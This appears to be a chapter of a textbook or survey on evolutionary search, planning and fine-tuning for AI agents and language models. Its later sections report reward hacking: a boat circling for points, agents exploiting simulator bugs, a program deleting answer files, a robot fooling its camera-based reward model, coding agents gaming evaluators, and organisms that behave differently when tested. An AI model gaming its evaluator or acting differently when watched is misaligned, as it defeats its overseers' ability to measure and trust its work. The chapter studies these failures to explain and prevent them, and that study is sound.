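The usual fix is to make the score measure progress along a route that works. In the corridor, the designer could add 0.5 for each step toward the large prize and subtract 0.5 for each step away from it. With a horizon of 4, moving right four times then scores 2. The best plan that collects the small prize goes left twice and then returns to the start, which scores 1. The agent therefore goes right, even though the large prize is beyond its horizon until it has moved once.

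If the bonus is only 0.2 per step, moving right four times scores 0.8, and the agent goes left. Potential-based bonuses cancel out over a complete run, but a plan that stops early keeps the potential of its last state. Here that potential serves as an estimate of the reward beyond the end of the plan, so a bad estimate will send the agent the wrong way.

If nobody knows which plan works, the search can favour variety. It can protect unusual plans from competition or, in novelty search, reward them for reaching unfamiliar states.

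### Fixed plans in a random world

An action sequence is an open-loop plan, meaning its later actions don't depend on what happens along the way. If a game includes chance, the same sequence may win in one simulation and lose in the next. A single simulation therefore gives an unreliable score, and choosing the highest-scoring of many plans favours lucky ones.

More searching didn't solve this in the 2017 parameter experiments. When Gaina and colleagues increased the budget from 480 to 1,920 calls, the win rate in deterministic games rose from 32.90% to 36.30%, but in games with random events it stayed at about 60%. The usual fix is to simulate each plan several times and average the scores, which leaves fewer calls for trying other plans. With five simulations per plan, a budget of 480 calls is enough for only four sequences of 20 actions.

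Planning again after every action also helps, because the agent can respond to what just happened. But it can still choose badly before new information arrives. Suppose a sure prize worth 0.6 lies to the left. Two doors lie to the right, one hiding a prize worth 1, and the agent will see which one when it gets there. Any fixed sequence must choose a door in advance, so going right scores 0.5 on average and the agent goes left. If the search accounted for the agent seeing where the prize is before choosing a door, going right would score 1.

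A search over policies can represent such a choice. Perez-Liebana and colleagues evolved small neural networks that read the game state and choose each action, and scored them in the forward model the same way as action sequences. The networks won 36.5% of games, compared with 44.8% for ordinary sequences, although they set records in some games where other methods had struggled. A network gives the search more to optimise with the same 1,000 model calls.

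An opponent is another source of uncertainty. Liu and colleagues evolved separate populations of plans for the agent and its opponent, and scored each plan against several of the other player's. In a battle between two spaceships, this version scored 87 out of 100 against a program that looks one step ahead, with draws counting as half. A version that assumed the opponent would move at random scored 58, but the two versions tied when they played each other.

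### Rewards beyond the horizon

A planner can't take a reward into account if none of its plans reach it. Alrasheed and colleagues showed that this limit remains even with a perfect forward model. Their planner used the cross-entropy method to look five steps ahead, with the real simulator in place of a learned model. The robot succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but 41% of the time when it was 20 steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded 40% of the time at 20 steps, so prediction errors were not the main problem. Too many plans ended at a similar distance from the target, so their scores were too close to show which plan was better.

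They then compared repairs on complete tasks, using the learned model, with an image of the finished task as the goal. An expert needs 16 to 53 steps for these tasks.

| Planner | Success |
|---|---|
| Looks 5 steps ahead, never checks the real outcome | 23% |
| Looks 5 steps ahead, observes and plans again after each step | 30% |
| Looks 30 steps ahead and plans again, with the same computation | 47% |
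| Looks 30 steps ahead and plans again, with six times the computation | 52% |
| Looks 5 steps ahead and plans again, with a subgoal 5 steps away | 76% |

Subgoals worked best, but they came from a recording of an expert completing the same task. *PILOT* (2026) tries to remove the need for such a recording by generating subgoals with a video prediction model. It also starts the cross-entropy search from a trained policy's suggestions.

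A longer horizon can make a good plan easier to find, even though it increases the number of possible plans. With a horizon of 10 in the corridor, 3,234 of the 59,049 plans reach the large prize, or about 1 in 18, compared with 1 in 243 at a horizon of 5. The share is higher because the agent can waste a few moves and still get there. A budget of 480 calls allows 96 random plans of five steps, which have about a 33% chance of including one that reaches the prize, or 48 plans of ten steps, which have about a 93% chance. In a puzzle where one wrong move makes the level unsolvable, the extra steps would not let the agent recover from a mistake.

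Game-playing programs can also adjust how far ahead they plan during a game. One version that Gaina and colleagues describe lengthens its plans by two actions when the plans' scores barely differ, and shortens them when the scores vary widely. Another adds random moves after the end of each plan to see what might happen next. In the group's tuning experiments, the program did best with these extra moves in 17 of the 20 games.

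### Plans that exploit errors in the model

A learned forward model will be wrong about some actions, and a planner that searches for the best predicted outcome tends to find these errors. Suppose that for 1 in 1,000 sequences, the model wrongly predicts that the robot will pass through a wall and reach its goal. A person who tested a few dozen sequences would probably not notice. A planner that simulated 9,000 random sequences would find about nine such sequences and rank them among the best plans, because each appears to reach the goal. A bug in a handwritten simulator can have the same effect.

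*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) compares planning to an adversarial attack on the agent's own forward model. In its example, a neural network learned to predict a chemical reactor's behavior from records of an ordinary controller running it. A planner then used the network to choose settings for three valves. The settings changed abruptly, unlike anything in the records, and the reactor's behavior differed significantly from the prediction. The planner used gradients rather than sampling plans, so the problem isn't specific to evolutionary methods.

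Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how the problem grows during a search. In one task, a simulated agent had to pass through a door in a wall to match a goal image. The cross-entropy method sampled 300 sequences in each round, and Tian and colleagues executed its current plan after every round. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept falling throughout. Within 30 rounds, the search had found a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems, but its plan after round 30 failed on 64 of those.

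The model's predictions gave no useful warning, since the plans that failed looked about as good as those that worked. Limiting actions to the range seen in training raised success to 52% but reduced it on two other tasks. Tian and colleagues had more success with a consistency check. They trained a small network to infer the agent's actions from two successive predicted states. If the inferred actions don't match the planned ones, the plan receives a penalty. The model predicts only one state for every five actions, and two successive states can reveal only the sum of those five, so the check compares sums.

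With the check, success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%, and planning took at most 3.1% longer on the models Tian and colleagues tested. Stopping the ordinary search at its best round would have given only 56%. They traced the errors in this task to position labels in the training data that disagreed with the images. A model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached 82%, so the check achieved most of the improvement that correcting the labels did.

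Other repairs make the planner less likely to choose unfamiliar plans. The 2019 reactor work penalises plans that don't resemble the training data, using a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore familiar trajectories from noisy copies. PETS trains five networks on different random samples of its experience and averages their predicted rewards. If one network wrongly predicts a reward of 10 and the other four correctly predict 0, the plan scores 2 and loses to a plan correctly predicted to earn 5. Averaging doesn't help when all five networks make the same error, but PETS also trains on the results of the plans it carries out, so a bad plan can provide the data that corrects the model.

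How much repair a planner needs depends on the task and the model. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on no more than 8%. Tian and colleagues suggest running the search on about 50 practice problems and executing the plan after every round to see whether further searching makes the results worse.

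## Evolving policies, prompts and programs

An evolved list of actions fits only one situation, but a search can instead evolve whatever generates the actions, such as a policy. A policy can react to surprises, and its owner can reuse it in another flat. The search also finishes before the agent starts work, so it can run for hours. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, its prompt and any program it works through, and researchers now evolve all three.

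### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy keeps a single policy, tries many slightly altered copies of it, and moves the policy's weights towards the copies that scored well. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used this update:

θ ← θ + (α/nσ)(F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ)

As in a policy gradient, θ stands for the policy's weights and α is the learning rate. There are n copies. Copy i has the weights θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of random numbers, one per weight, and σ sets how much the copies differ from the original. Fᵢ is copy i's score after a complete run.

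Suppose a policy has two weights, and the search tries two perturbations and their mirror images:

| Perturbation ε | Score F | F × ε |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 12 | (12, 6) |
| (−1, −0.5) | 8 | (−8, −4) |
| (−0.5, 1) | 9 | (−4.5, 9) |
| (0.5, −1) | 11 | (5.5, −11) |

The last column averages (1.25, 0). With α at 0.01 and σ at 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.125 and the second stays the same, which is the right direction if only the first weight affects the score. No copy survives into the next round, but even the worst one contributes, because the search uses its low score to steer away from that direction. Salimans and colleagues also used mirrored pairs, and they replaced the raw scores with ranks so that one outlier could not dominate the average.

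### What the method gains and loses

Policy gradients and evolution strategies both add randomness and reinforce whatever scores well. A policy gradient randomises every action, so its update contains a term for each step of the run, and the variance of the update grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. An evolution strategy randomises the weights once per run, so the variance of its update doesn't depend on the run's length. It also doesn't need discounting, value estimates or a way to assign credit to individual actions. Salimans and colleagues trained agents to play *Pong* with a new decision on every frame, or on every second, third or fourth frame, and learning took about the same time in each case.

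The work is also easy to divide among computers. If every machine has the others' random seeds, it can reconstruct their perturbations, so each machine has to send only its score. Teaching a simulated humanoid to walk took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

The drawback is that a whole run yields a single number. A cleaning robot's sensor may have recorded when each gram of dust arrived, but the evolution strategy uses only the total. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate the resulting noise exactly for a score that changes linearly with the weights. With d weights in one matrix and N mirrored pairs of ordinary random perturbations, the expected squared error of the gradient estimate is (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the true gradient. For 10,000 weights and 100 pairs, that ratio is about 100, so the estimate is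 mostly noise. Training can still make progress because the errors point in different directions at each step, while the gradient's direction stays roughly the same, and because much of the noise falls on combinations of weights that hardly affect the score.

The 2017 results fit this account. On 51 Atari games, the evolved policies did better than published results for A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method of the time, in 23 games and worse in 28. The differences were often large. The evolved policies scored 11,200 points to A3C's 106 in *Kangaroo*, but 9.5 to A3C's 551.6 in *Breakout*. Matching A3C usually took three to ten times as much game data, although not calculating gradients saved roughly two-thirds of the computing. On simulated robots, the evolution strategy needed about 0.6 times as many steps as a policy-gradient method to match that method's final performance on a running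 robot, but nearly eight times as many on a walking one.

Perturbing the weights also led some humanoids to walk sideways or backwards, which Salimans and colleagues never saw with policy gradients. But the method was brittle on some Atari games until they changed the network, because a randomly altered policy tended to choose the same action whatever was on the screen.

### Fine-tuning language models

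*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used an evolution strategy to train seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, although researchers had long assumed that a search over billions of weights would be hopeless. Each update used only 30 perturbed copies of the model. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. The evolution strategy beat two reinforcement learning methods on every model, including group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem. For the same number of evaluated training examples, accuracy rose by an average of 36.4 percentage points with the evolution strategy and about 21 with GRPO. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 0.1% to 14.4% with the evolution strategy but stayed at or below 0.5% with reinforcement learning.

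Two later comparisons found a smaller gap or none. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used two of the same models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems, and GRPO did better in seven of eight comparisons. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model with 4 billion weights on four tasks, including chemistry and reading comprehension. The evolution strategy led on three tasks after 100 updates and on all four, by 1.5 to 5.2 points, after 300. The table gives Countdown accuracy in per cent.

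| Model | Study | Evolution strategy | Best reinforcement learning result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Hoy and colleagues | 78.6 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 66.8 | 55.1 |

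For the Llama model, the evolution strategy's score barely differs between the two studies, while the reinforcement learning score is more than twice as high in the later one. For the smaller Qwen model, the reinforcement learning score is almost four times as high. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the implementation of GRPO, its settings or the method of evaluation may explain the difference. The two groups' GRPO scores differ more than the two methods' scores do within either study, so the large early advantage is probably due more to that particular comparison than to evolution.

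Larger populations would reduce the noise, but every copy of a large model needs its own perturbation. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, that means almost 17 million random numbers. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) instead generate two lists of 4,096 numbers and multiply them to fill the matrix. With large populations, their method, EGGROLL, made training about a hundred times faster for models with billions of weights. In one experiment, the population exceeded a million. Sarkar and colleagues describe EGGROLL as competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks.

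The shortcut reduces accuracy only slightly. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that it raises the variance of the update by just 0.098% at this matrix size. They also dropped the mirror images and compared each copy's score with the average of the others, much like the baseline in a policy gradient. With these changes, a model with 14 billion weights reached 52.8% on a set of 500 mathematics problems in about 29 hours of training, compared with 44.7% for the original EGGROLL. They did not run reinforcement learning, so how the two approaches compare at that size remains unclear.

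An evolution strategy can also use scores that are awkward for ordinary training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a score that depends on how well a model's direct answer agrees with its separate answer to a question about what it knows. The search only has to run each altered model on both questions and compute one number from the answers.

### Drifting weights and forgotten skills

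The two methods reach similar accuracy by very different routes. In the experiments of Hoy and colleagues, the evolution strategy moved the model's weights 87 to 107 times as far from their starting point as GRPO did. They explain most of this distance as a random walk. Along directions that don't affect the score, nothing pulls the weights back, so the noise of each update simply accumulates. The squared distance should then be about

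α²dT/N

after T updates, where d is the number of weights and N the number of perturbed copies. Their settings were α = 0.00075 and N = 30, with 4 billion weights. The formula gives a distance of about 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.28 and 173.00. Nearly all of the movement was therefore noise, with the useful change hidden inside it.

Noise that doesn't affect Countdown may still harm performance on other tasks. Hoy and colleagues trained their model on four tasks in turn, with 100 updates for each. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, its score rose by 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. With 300 updates per task, the evolution strategy also clearly worsened performance on the tasks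 the model had learned earlier.

Abdi and colleagues saw something similar within a single task. Their model had almost reached its best Countdown score after about 200 updates, but its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed level. Stopping early is an obvious remedy. A larger population might also help, since the random-walk formula implies that one 100 times as large would cut the drift to a tenth if the other settings stayed the same.

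### Is an evolution strategy harder to fool?

Qiu and colleagues claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking. They trained a model with 7 billion weights to give short answers, rewarding it only for how close each answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. With GRPO, the model sometimes answered with a few meaningless symbols unless a strong enough penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. With the evolution strategy, the model earned similar rewards but did not do this in any run, even without a penalty.

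They argue that an evolution strategy maximises the average score of many altered copies of a policy. Suppose a trick earns 10 points but works in only 30% of the copies, and the rest earn 2. The average is 4.4, so a policy that does the task as intended and earns 8 in every copy scores higher. A method that scores only the central policy would select the trick. But averaging protects only against fragile tricks. It won't help if nearly every copy of a model can collect the reward by producing something short and useless.

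The evidence also comes from only one task and one model, with four runs per setting. Qiu and colleagues say their account of the mechanism still needs direct evidence. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) argues more generally that the risk depends on whether a method can reach the behaviour that the evaluator overrates, and that no type of optimisation is safest in every case.

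### Rewarding novelty

Averaging over a cloud of copies smooths out small bumps in the score, but an evolution strategy still moves towards whatever scores higher nearby. If the score is deceptive, as in the corridor with two prizes, it can get stuck at a local optimum.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed an alternative called novelty search, which rewards behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour instead of rewarding progress. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. One version of the search scored each robot by how close it ended to the goal. Novelty search scored it by the average distance from its final position to the nearest final positions of other robots, drawn from the current population and an archive of earlier ones. If those neighbours were 2, 3 and 4 units away, the robot's novelty was 3. Novelty search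 used the goal only to stop the search when a robot reached it.

In the harder of two mazes, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and the search for progress in 3. The search for progress did no better than choosing parents at random, which succeeded in 4. In the easier maze, novelty search and the search for progress always succeeded, but the search for progress needed about three times as many trials.

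The hard maze has dead ends close to the goal, while the route to the goal first leads away from it. When robots are scored by distance to the goal, one stuck in a dead end outscores one that has gone a short way along the right path, and its descendants fill the population. Under novelty search, a dead end loses its value once several robots have stopped there, and the next robot to reach an unfamiliar corridor becomes a parent. Reaching new places also requires skills that a robot needs to reach the goal, such as avoiding walls and turning through gaps.

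Novelty search works in this maze because the maze is enclosed and Lehman and Stanley described each run only by where the robot ended up. New end points soon run out, so the search has to find the goal eventually. When they opened the outer wall, novelty search rarely succeeded, because a robot could always be novel by wandering farther away. A cleaning robot could leave a flat dirty in countless new ways, so the designer would have to decide which differences count as novel.

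### Programs that a language model rewrites

Random changes are a poor way to improve a program, because most of them stop it from running. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes instead. The models fill the role Turing had expected an experimenter to play, which was to trace the cause of a weakness and think of a suitable mutation.

*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes a system that keeps a population of programs, has a language model alter or refine them, scores the results, and feeds the best back into later generations. The language model's weights never change.

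One of the problems is to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that their radii add up to as much as possible. A generation might go like this:

1. The system picks a stored program, favouring high scores but also variety. Suppose this one places 25 equal circles in a grid and squeezes a small one into a gap, for a total of 2.541.
2. It gives a language model the program, its score and some other programs from the population.
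3. The language model suggests replacing the grid with a routine that adjusts all the centres and radii together.
4. The evaluator runs the new program, checks that no circles overlap or cross the edge, and adds up the radii.
5. If the total is good enough, the new program joins the population and can become a parent.

AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586 on this problem and improved several other known mathematical results. The method suits any task whose solutions a program can score, including the design of reward functions. But it depends on the evaluator as much as any other search does, and some evolved coding agents have obtained undeserved scores from their evaluators.

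It is less certain how much the evolution contributes. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. One method asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. The table shows results for three of the nine problems.

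| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent programs | Building on earlier programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Equal spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and building on earlier programs did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so small differences mean little. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, which may explain its clear lead on the spheres. But building on randomly chosen earlier programs matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems. Gaina and colleagues had seen the same pattern when searching for action lists in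 video games on a small budget.

How people set up a problem mattered more than the search. For the uncertainty inequality, all the methods improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs could explore a wider class of functions, all the methods they tested reached 0.3482, a further gain almost 20 times as large. Expert hints also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found its best circle packing in all three runs with hints in its prompt and in one of three without them. The choice of language model may matter less on such problems, since *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that three different models beat AlphaEvolve's published result on a circle-packing problem without retuning.

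Gideoni and colleagues also tested searches for programs that solve competition mathematics through a series of calls to a language model. Scores varied so much between repetitions that the searches tended to pick programs that had scored well by luck. On new problems, the chosen programs all did worse than a simple program that takes the most common of several answers from the model.

### Prompts that a language model rewrites

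A prompt is easier to evolve than a program, since almost any readable instruction will run. The best-known method is GEPA, which Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025. Suppose it is improving the instructions of a system that answers questions by searching documents. In one generation, GEPA:

1. picks a prompt from its pool, choosing among those that score best on at least one test question, so that a prompt with a rare strength is not lost;
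2. runs the system on a few training questions and records its reasoning, its searches and any comments from the evaluator;
3. gives this record to a language model, which might notice that the second search often repeats the first and add an instruction to look for the missing name;
4. tries the new prompt on the same few questions and discards it if the score has not improved;
5. otherwise scores it on the full set of test questions and adds it to the pool.

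GEPA sometimes also combines parts of two successful prompts.

GEPA can learn much more from each trial than a single number. A policy gradient learns from a reward of 0 that the answer was wrong, while the trial's record may show which search failed and why. Written feedback is the kind of symbolic channel that Turing wanted alongside rewards and punishments. Agrawal and colleagues reported that GEPA outperformed GRPO on average across their tasks, using up to 35 times fewer trials.

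That advantage depends on the task. Wahi cites Chang and Chen's *Naive Prompt Optimization* (2026), in which a simpler prompt search gave competitive results and GRPO did better on some tasks. He suggests separately comparing how informative the feedback is, how efficiently the search uses it, and which behaviours each method can produce. A prompt works well when a rule or an example can express the desired change, whereas training the weights makes more sense when no instruction reliably produces the behaviour.

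A prompt is also easy to read, compare with earlier versions and revert, unlike a billion altered weights. But its effects can be hard to predict from the text, and an evolved prompt can score higher just by using words the evaluator rewards.

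## Reward hacking in games, simulations and robots

A cleaning robot that tips out its dust to collect it again earns points without serving the intended objective, as does an evolved prompt that scores higher because of its wording. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proposes a formal definition of reward hacking and examines when a proxy reward makes it possible.

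### When a proxy is hackable

The definition compares the proxy with a true reward, which expresses what the designer actually wants. Let J be the average return of a policy. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy while lowering the true reward.

In one of their examples, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic:

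| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

The first policy scores higher on the proxy, but the owner prefers the second, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that counted both the attic and the bedroom would be unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. It would still leave out the kitchen, but the kitchen is never worth more than either of those rooms.

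Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in value also depends on the values. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy gives 2 points for cleaning the attic and bedroom and only 1 for cleaning the kitchen, although the owner values the clean kitchen more (3 versus 2.5).

Even the proxy that counts two rooms becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose a policy always cleans the kitchen, never cleans the bedroom, and cleans the attic nine times in ten. Its average proxy return is 0.9 and its average true return is 1.9. If the robot instead always cleans the attic and nothing else, the proxy return rises to 1 and the true return falls to 1.

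Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the agent can follow any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The proof relies on a policy's return being a sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. If both returns vary across policies but do not increase in exactly the same direction, a slight change in a policy's action probabilities can raise one return and lower the other. The result still holds if the agent considers only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy.

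A useful unhackable proxy can exist for a finite list of policies because there are gaps between them. Skalse and colleagues proved that one always exists under a mild condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later corrected. The corrected condition is that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one straight line.

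A hackable proxy may never cause trouble. Skalse and colleagues' definition, which they call "arguably too strict", counts every pair of policies, however unlikely training is to reach them. For example, a dishwashing score is hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty, though no one expects a robot to find that policy while learning to wash dishes.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy reward must correlate with the true reward in situations the base policy encounters, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, note that the two rewards can differ by any amount in situations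 the base policy never reaches, and that optimisation may lead an agent into those situations.

### A race with no points for finishing

This probably happened in the boat race that OpenAI described in 2016. Players of the game CoastRunners earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the game does not directly reward progress around it. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark. The trained agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

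People trying to win the race hit targets along the way, so for them a high score and a good race may well go together. The agent trained only on the score, and it earned more by circling than it could have from any normal lap.

DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, which would make the boat's failure similar to the circling bicycle's. But a potential-based bonus would not have been enough to fix it, because the rest of the score did not favour finishing the race.

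### Errors in simulators and games

Even when a score measures the right thing, agents can raise it by exploiting errors in the simulated physics. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. In one, Karl Sims was evolving creatures made of connected blocks to swim. His simulator used the Euler method, which assumes that speed stays constant during each short time step. The resulting errors were harmless in ordinary movement but built up in very fast movement. Creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts gained energy from these errors and shot through the water.

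A later simulator for soft robots saved computing time by using longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The search reduced the bodies to a few cells. A robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground during one long step, before the program detected the collision. The program pushed them back out, and the repeated pushes made the robot vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The researchers had to raise the minimum body size, increase the damping on contact with the ground and change how the program chose its time step.

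In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that favoured low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers, but the best one would have been a terrible way to stop a real plane. The controllers produced forces too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero.

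Commercial games contain exploitable errors too. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play Atari games with a simple evolution strategy. In each round, 798 altered copies of a network played one episode each, and the search combined the 50 with the highest scores. In *Q\*bert*, where the player jumps between platforms, one agent completed the first level and then began jumping around, seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the next level, but the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at about 24,000 and report that even the developers of another version of the game had not known about the bug.

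The agent could not trigger the bug reliably. With the same weights but different starting conditions, it scored poorly in 22 of 30 test runs. Its average score was still 263,242, compared with 16,673 and 5,137 for the networks from the other two training runs. Unreliable exploits can survive this kind of selection because each altered copy plays only once, so a copy that happens to trigger the bug ranks near the top.

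The problem also occurs on real hardware. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. It worked perfectly, but only at the temperature of his laboratory, and it relied on quirks of that particular chip. Skalse and colleagues mention another evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own.

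### Avoiding a loss by waiting

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) presents Playfun, a program that plays Nintendo games. The paper appeared at a humorous conference, but the program is real. Playfun first examines a recording of a person playing and finds which of the console's 2,048 bytes of memory tend to go up. It also finds combinations of bytes that do, such as the world number followed by the level number, since the level number alone drops when a new world begins. It then searches for button presses that make these values rise. Murphy reported that the method worked on dozens of games without modification, though some of the results were "hilariously bad".

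The search resembles rolling horizon evolution. Playfun keeps 40 candidate action sequences, or futures, each lasting between about one and 13 seconds. It tests them in an emulator, a program that reproduces the console accurately enough to predict the results of each sequence. It plays the most promising next ten frames, which last a sixth of a second, then replaces some of the worst futures with altered copies of the best.

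The proxy here is rising memory values, but some values, such as the console's frame count and its position in the music, rise whatever the player does. While Murphy was tuning the program, the sequence "press no buttons" sometimes filled every candidate future. He had to limit how strongly the search could favour any one sequence and keep some futures completely random. In another case, Mario jumped onto a ledge to collect coins and reached a dead end. The counters kept rising and the screen kept scrolling slightly, so the program left him jumping against a wall until time ran out.

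A search over button presses can also include the pause button. Suppose the player has 500 points and is about to lose, which would reset the score to 0. Pausing keeps the score at 500, while every future in which the game continues ends at 0, so the search will pause. It faces the same choice a moment later, so it will stay paused for as long as it runs. The designer wanted a program that avoids losing by playing well, but never letting the game continue protects the score equally well. Playfun seemed to pause in *Bubble Bobble*, which Murphy took as a sign that all its candidate futures were bad.

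### Measurements that miss the task

Many of the cases that Lehman and colleagues collected involve a working simulator and a score that measures something close to the task:

| What the score measured | What the search found | What the score missed |
|---|---|---|
| A creature's average speed along the ground over ten seconds | A tall, rigid body that falls over | Whether the creature could walk |
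| The greatest height of a creature's centre of gravity | A tall tower that never moves | Whether it left the ground |
| The height reached by the block that started lowest | A long pole that tips over and swings its foot into the air | Whether it jumped |
| Whether a sorting program's output was in order | A program that always returns an empty list | Whether the output contained the numbers |
| How closely a program's output matched stored answers | A program that deletes the files of answers | Whether the answers were still there |

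The second and third scores come from the same project. Peter Krcah changed the measure to exclude towers, and some new creatures then scored nearly ten times better. He discovered why only by watching them move. The last two rows come from work with GenProg, an evolutionary system for repairing faulty programs. Once one program had deleted the answers, the evaluator gave every other candidate a perfect score, so the scores no longer distinguished good repairs from bad ones. Language-model coding agents have since found similar shortcuts.

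A learned reward model can also make this kind of mistake. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2017 case in which OpenAI researchers were training a robot to grasp an object. The robot positioned itself between the camera and the object, and the reward model rewarded it for this. From a single viewpoint, a gripper in front of an object can look much like a gripper around it. A second camera at another angle would probably have shown the difference, although training might then have found a position that looked like a grasp from both angles.

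A test can also lose its value because agents behave differently in it than they do elsewhere. Charles Ofria wanted to study simulated organisms without letting mutations speed up their replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the surviving organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

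Ofria then used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the normal environment, but replication rates still rose. Some organisms only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication in the normal environment and eliminating any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

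### Exploiting a flaw without understanding it

Neither training method requires the agent to know where the loophole is, as a person who cheats usually does. A policy gradient treats points from a badly placed group of targets just like points from good racing. If the boat hits a target while turning, training can reinforce the turn, and later hits can reinforce more turning until the boat goes in a circle. The evolution strategy used only the episode scores. The *Q\*bert* network received a stack of four recent screen images and had no access to the game's code. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain the bug themselves. The search could exploit it as long as some altered network triggered it and got the points.

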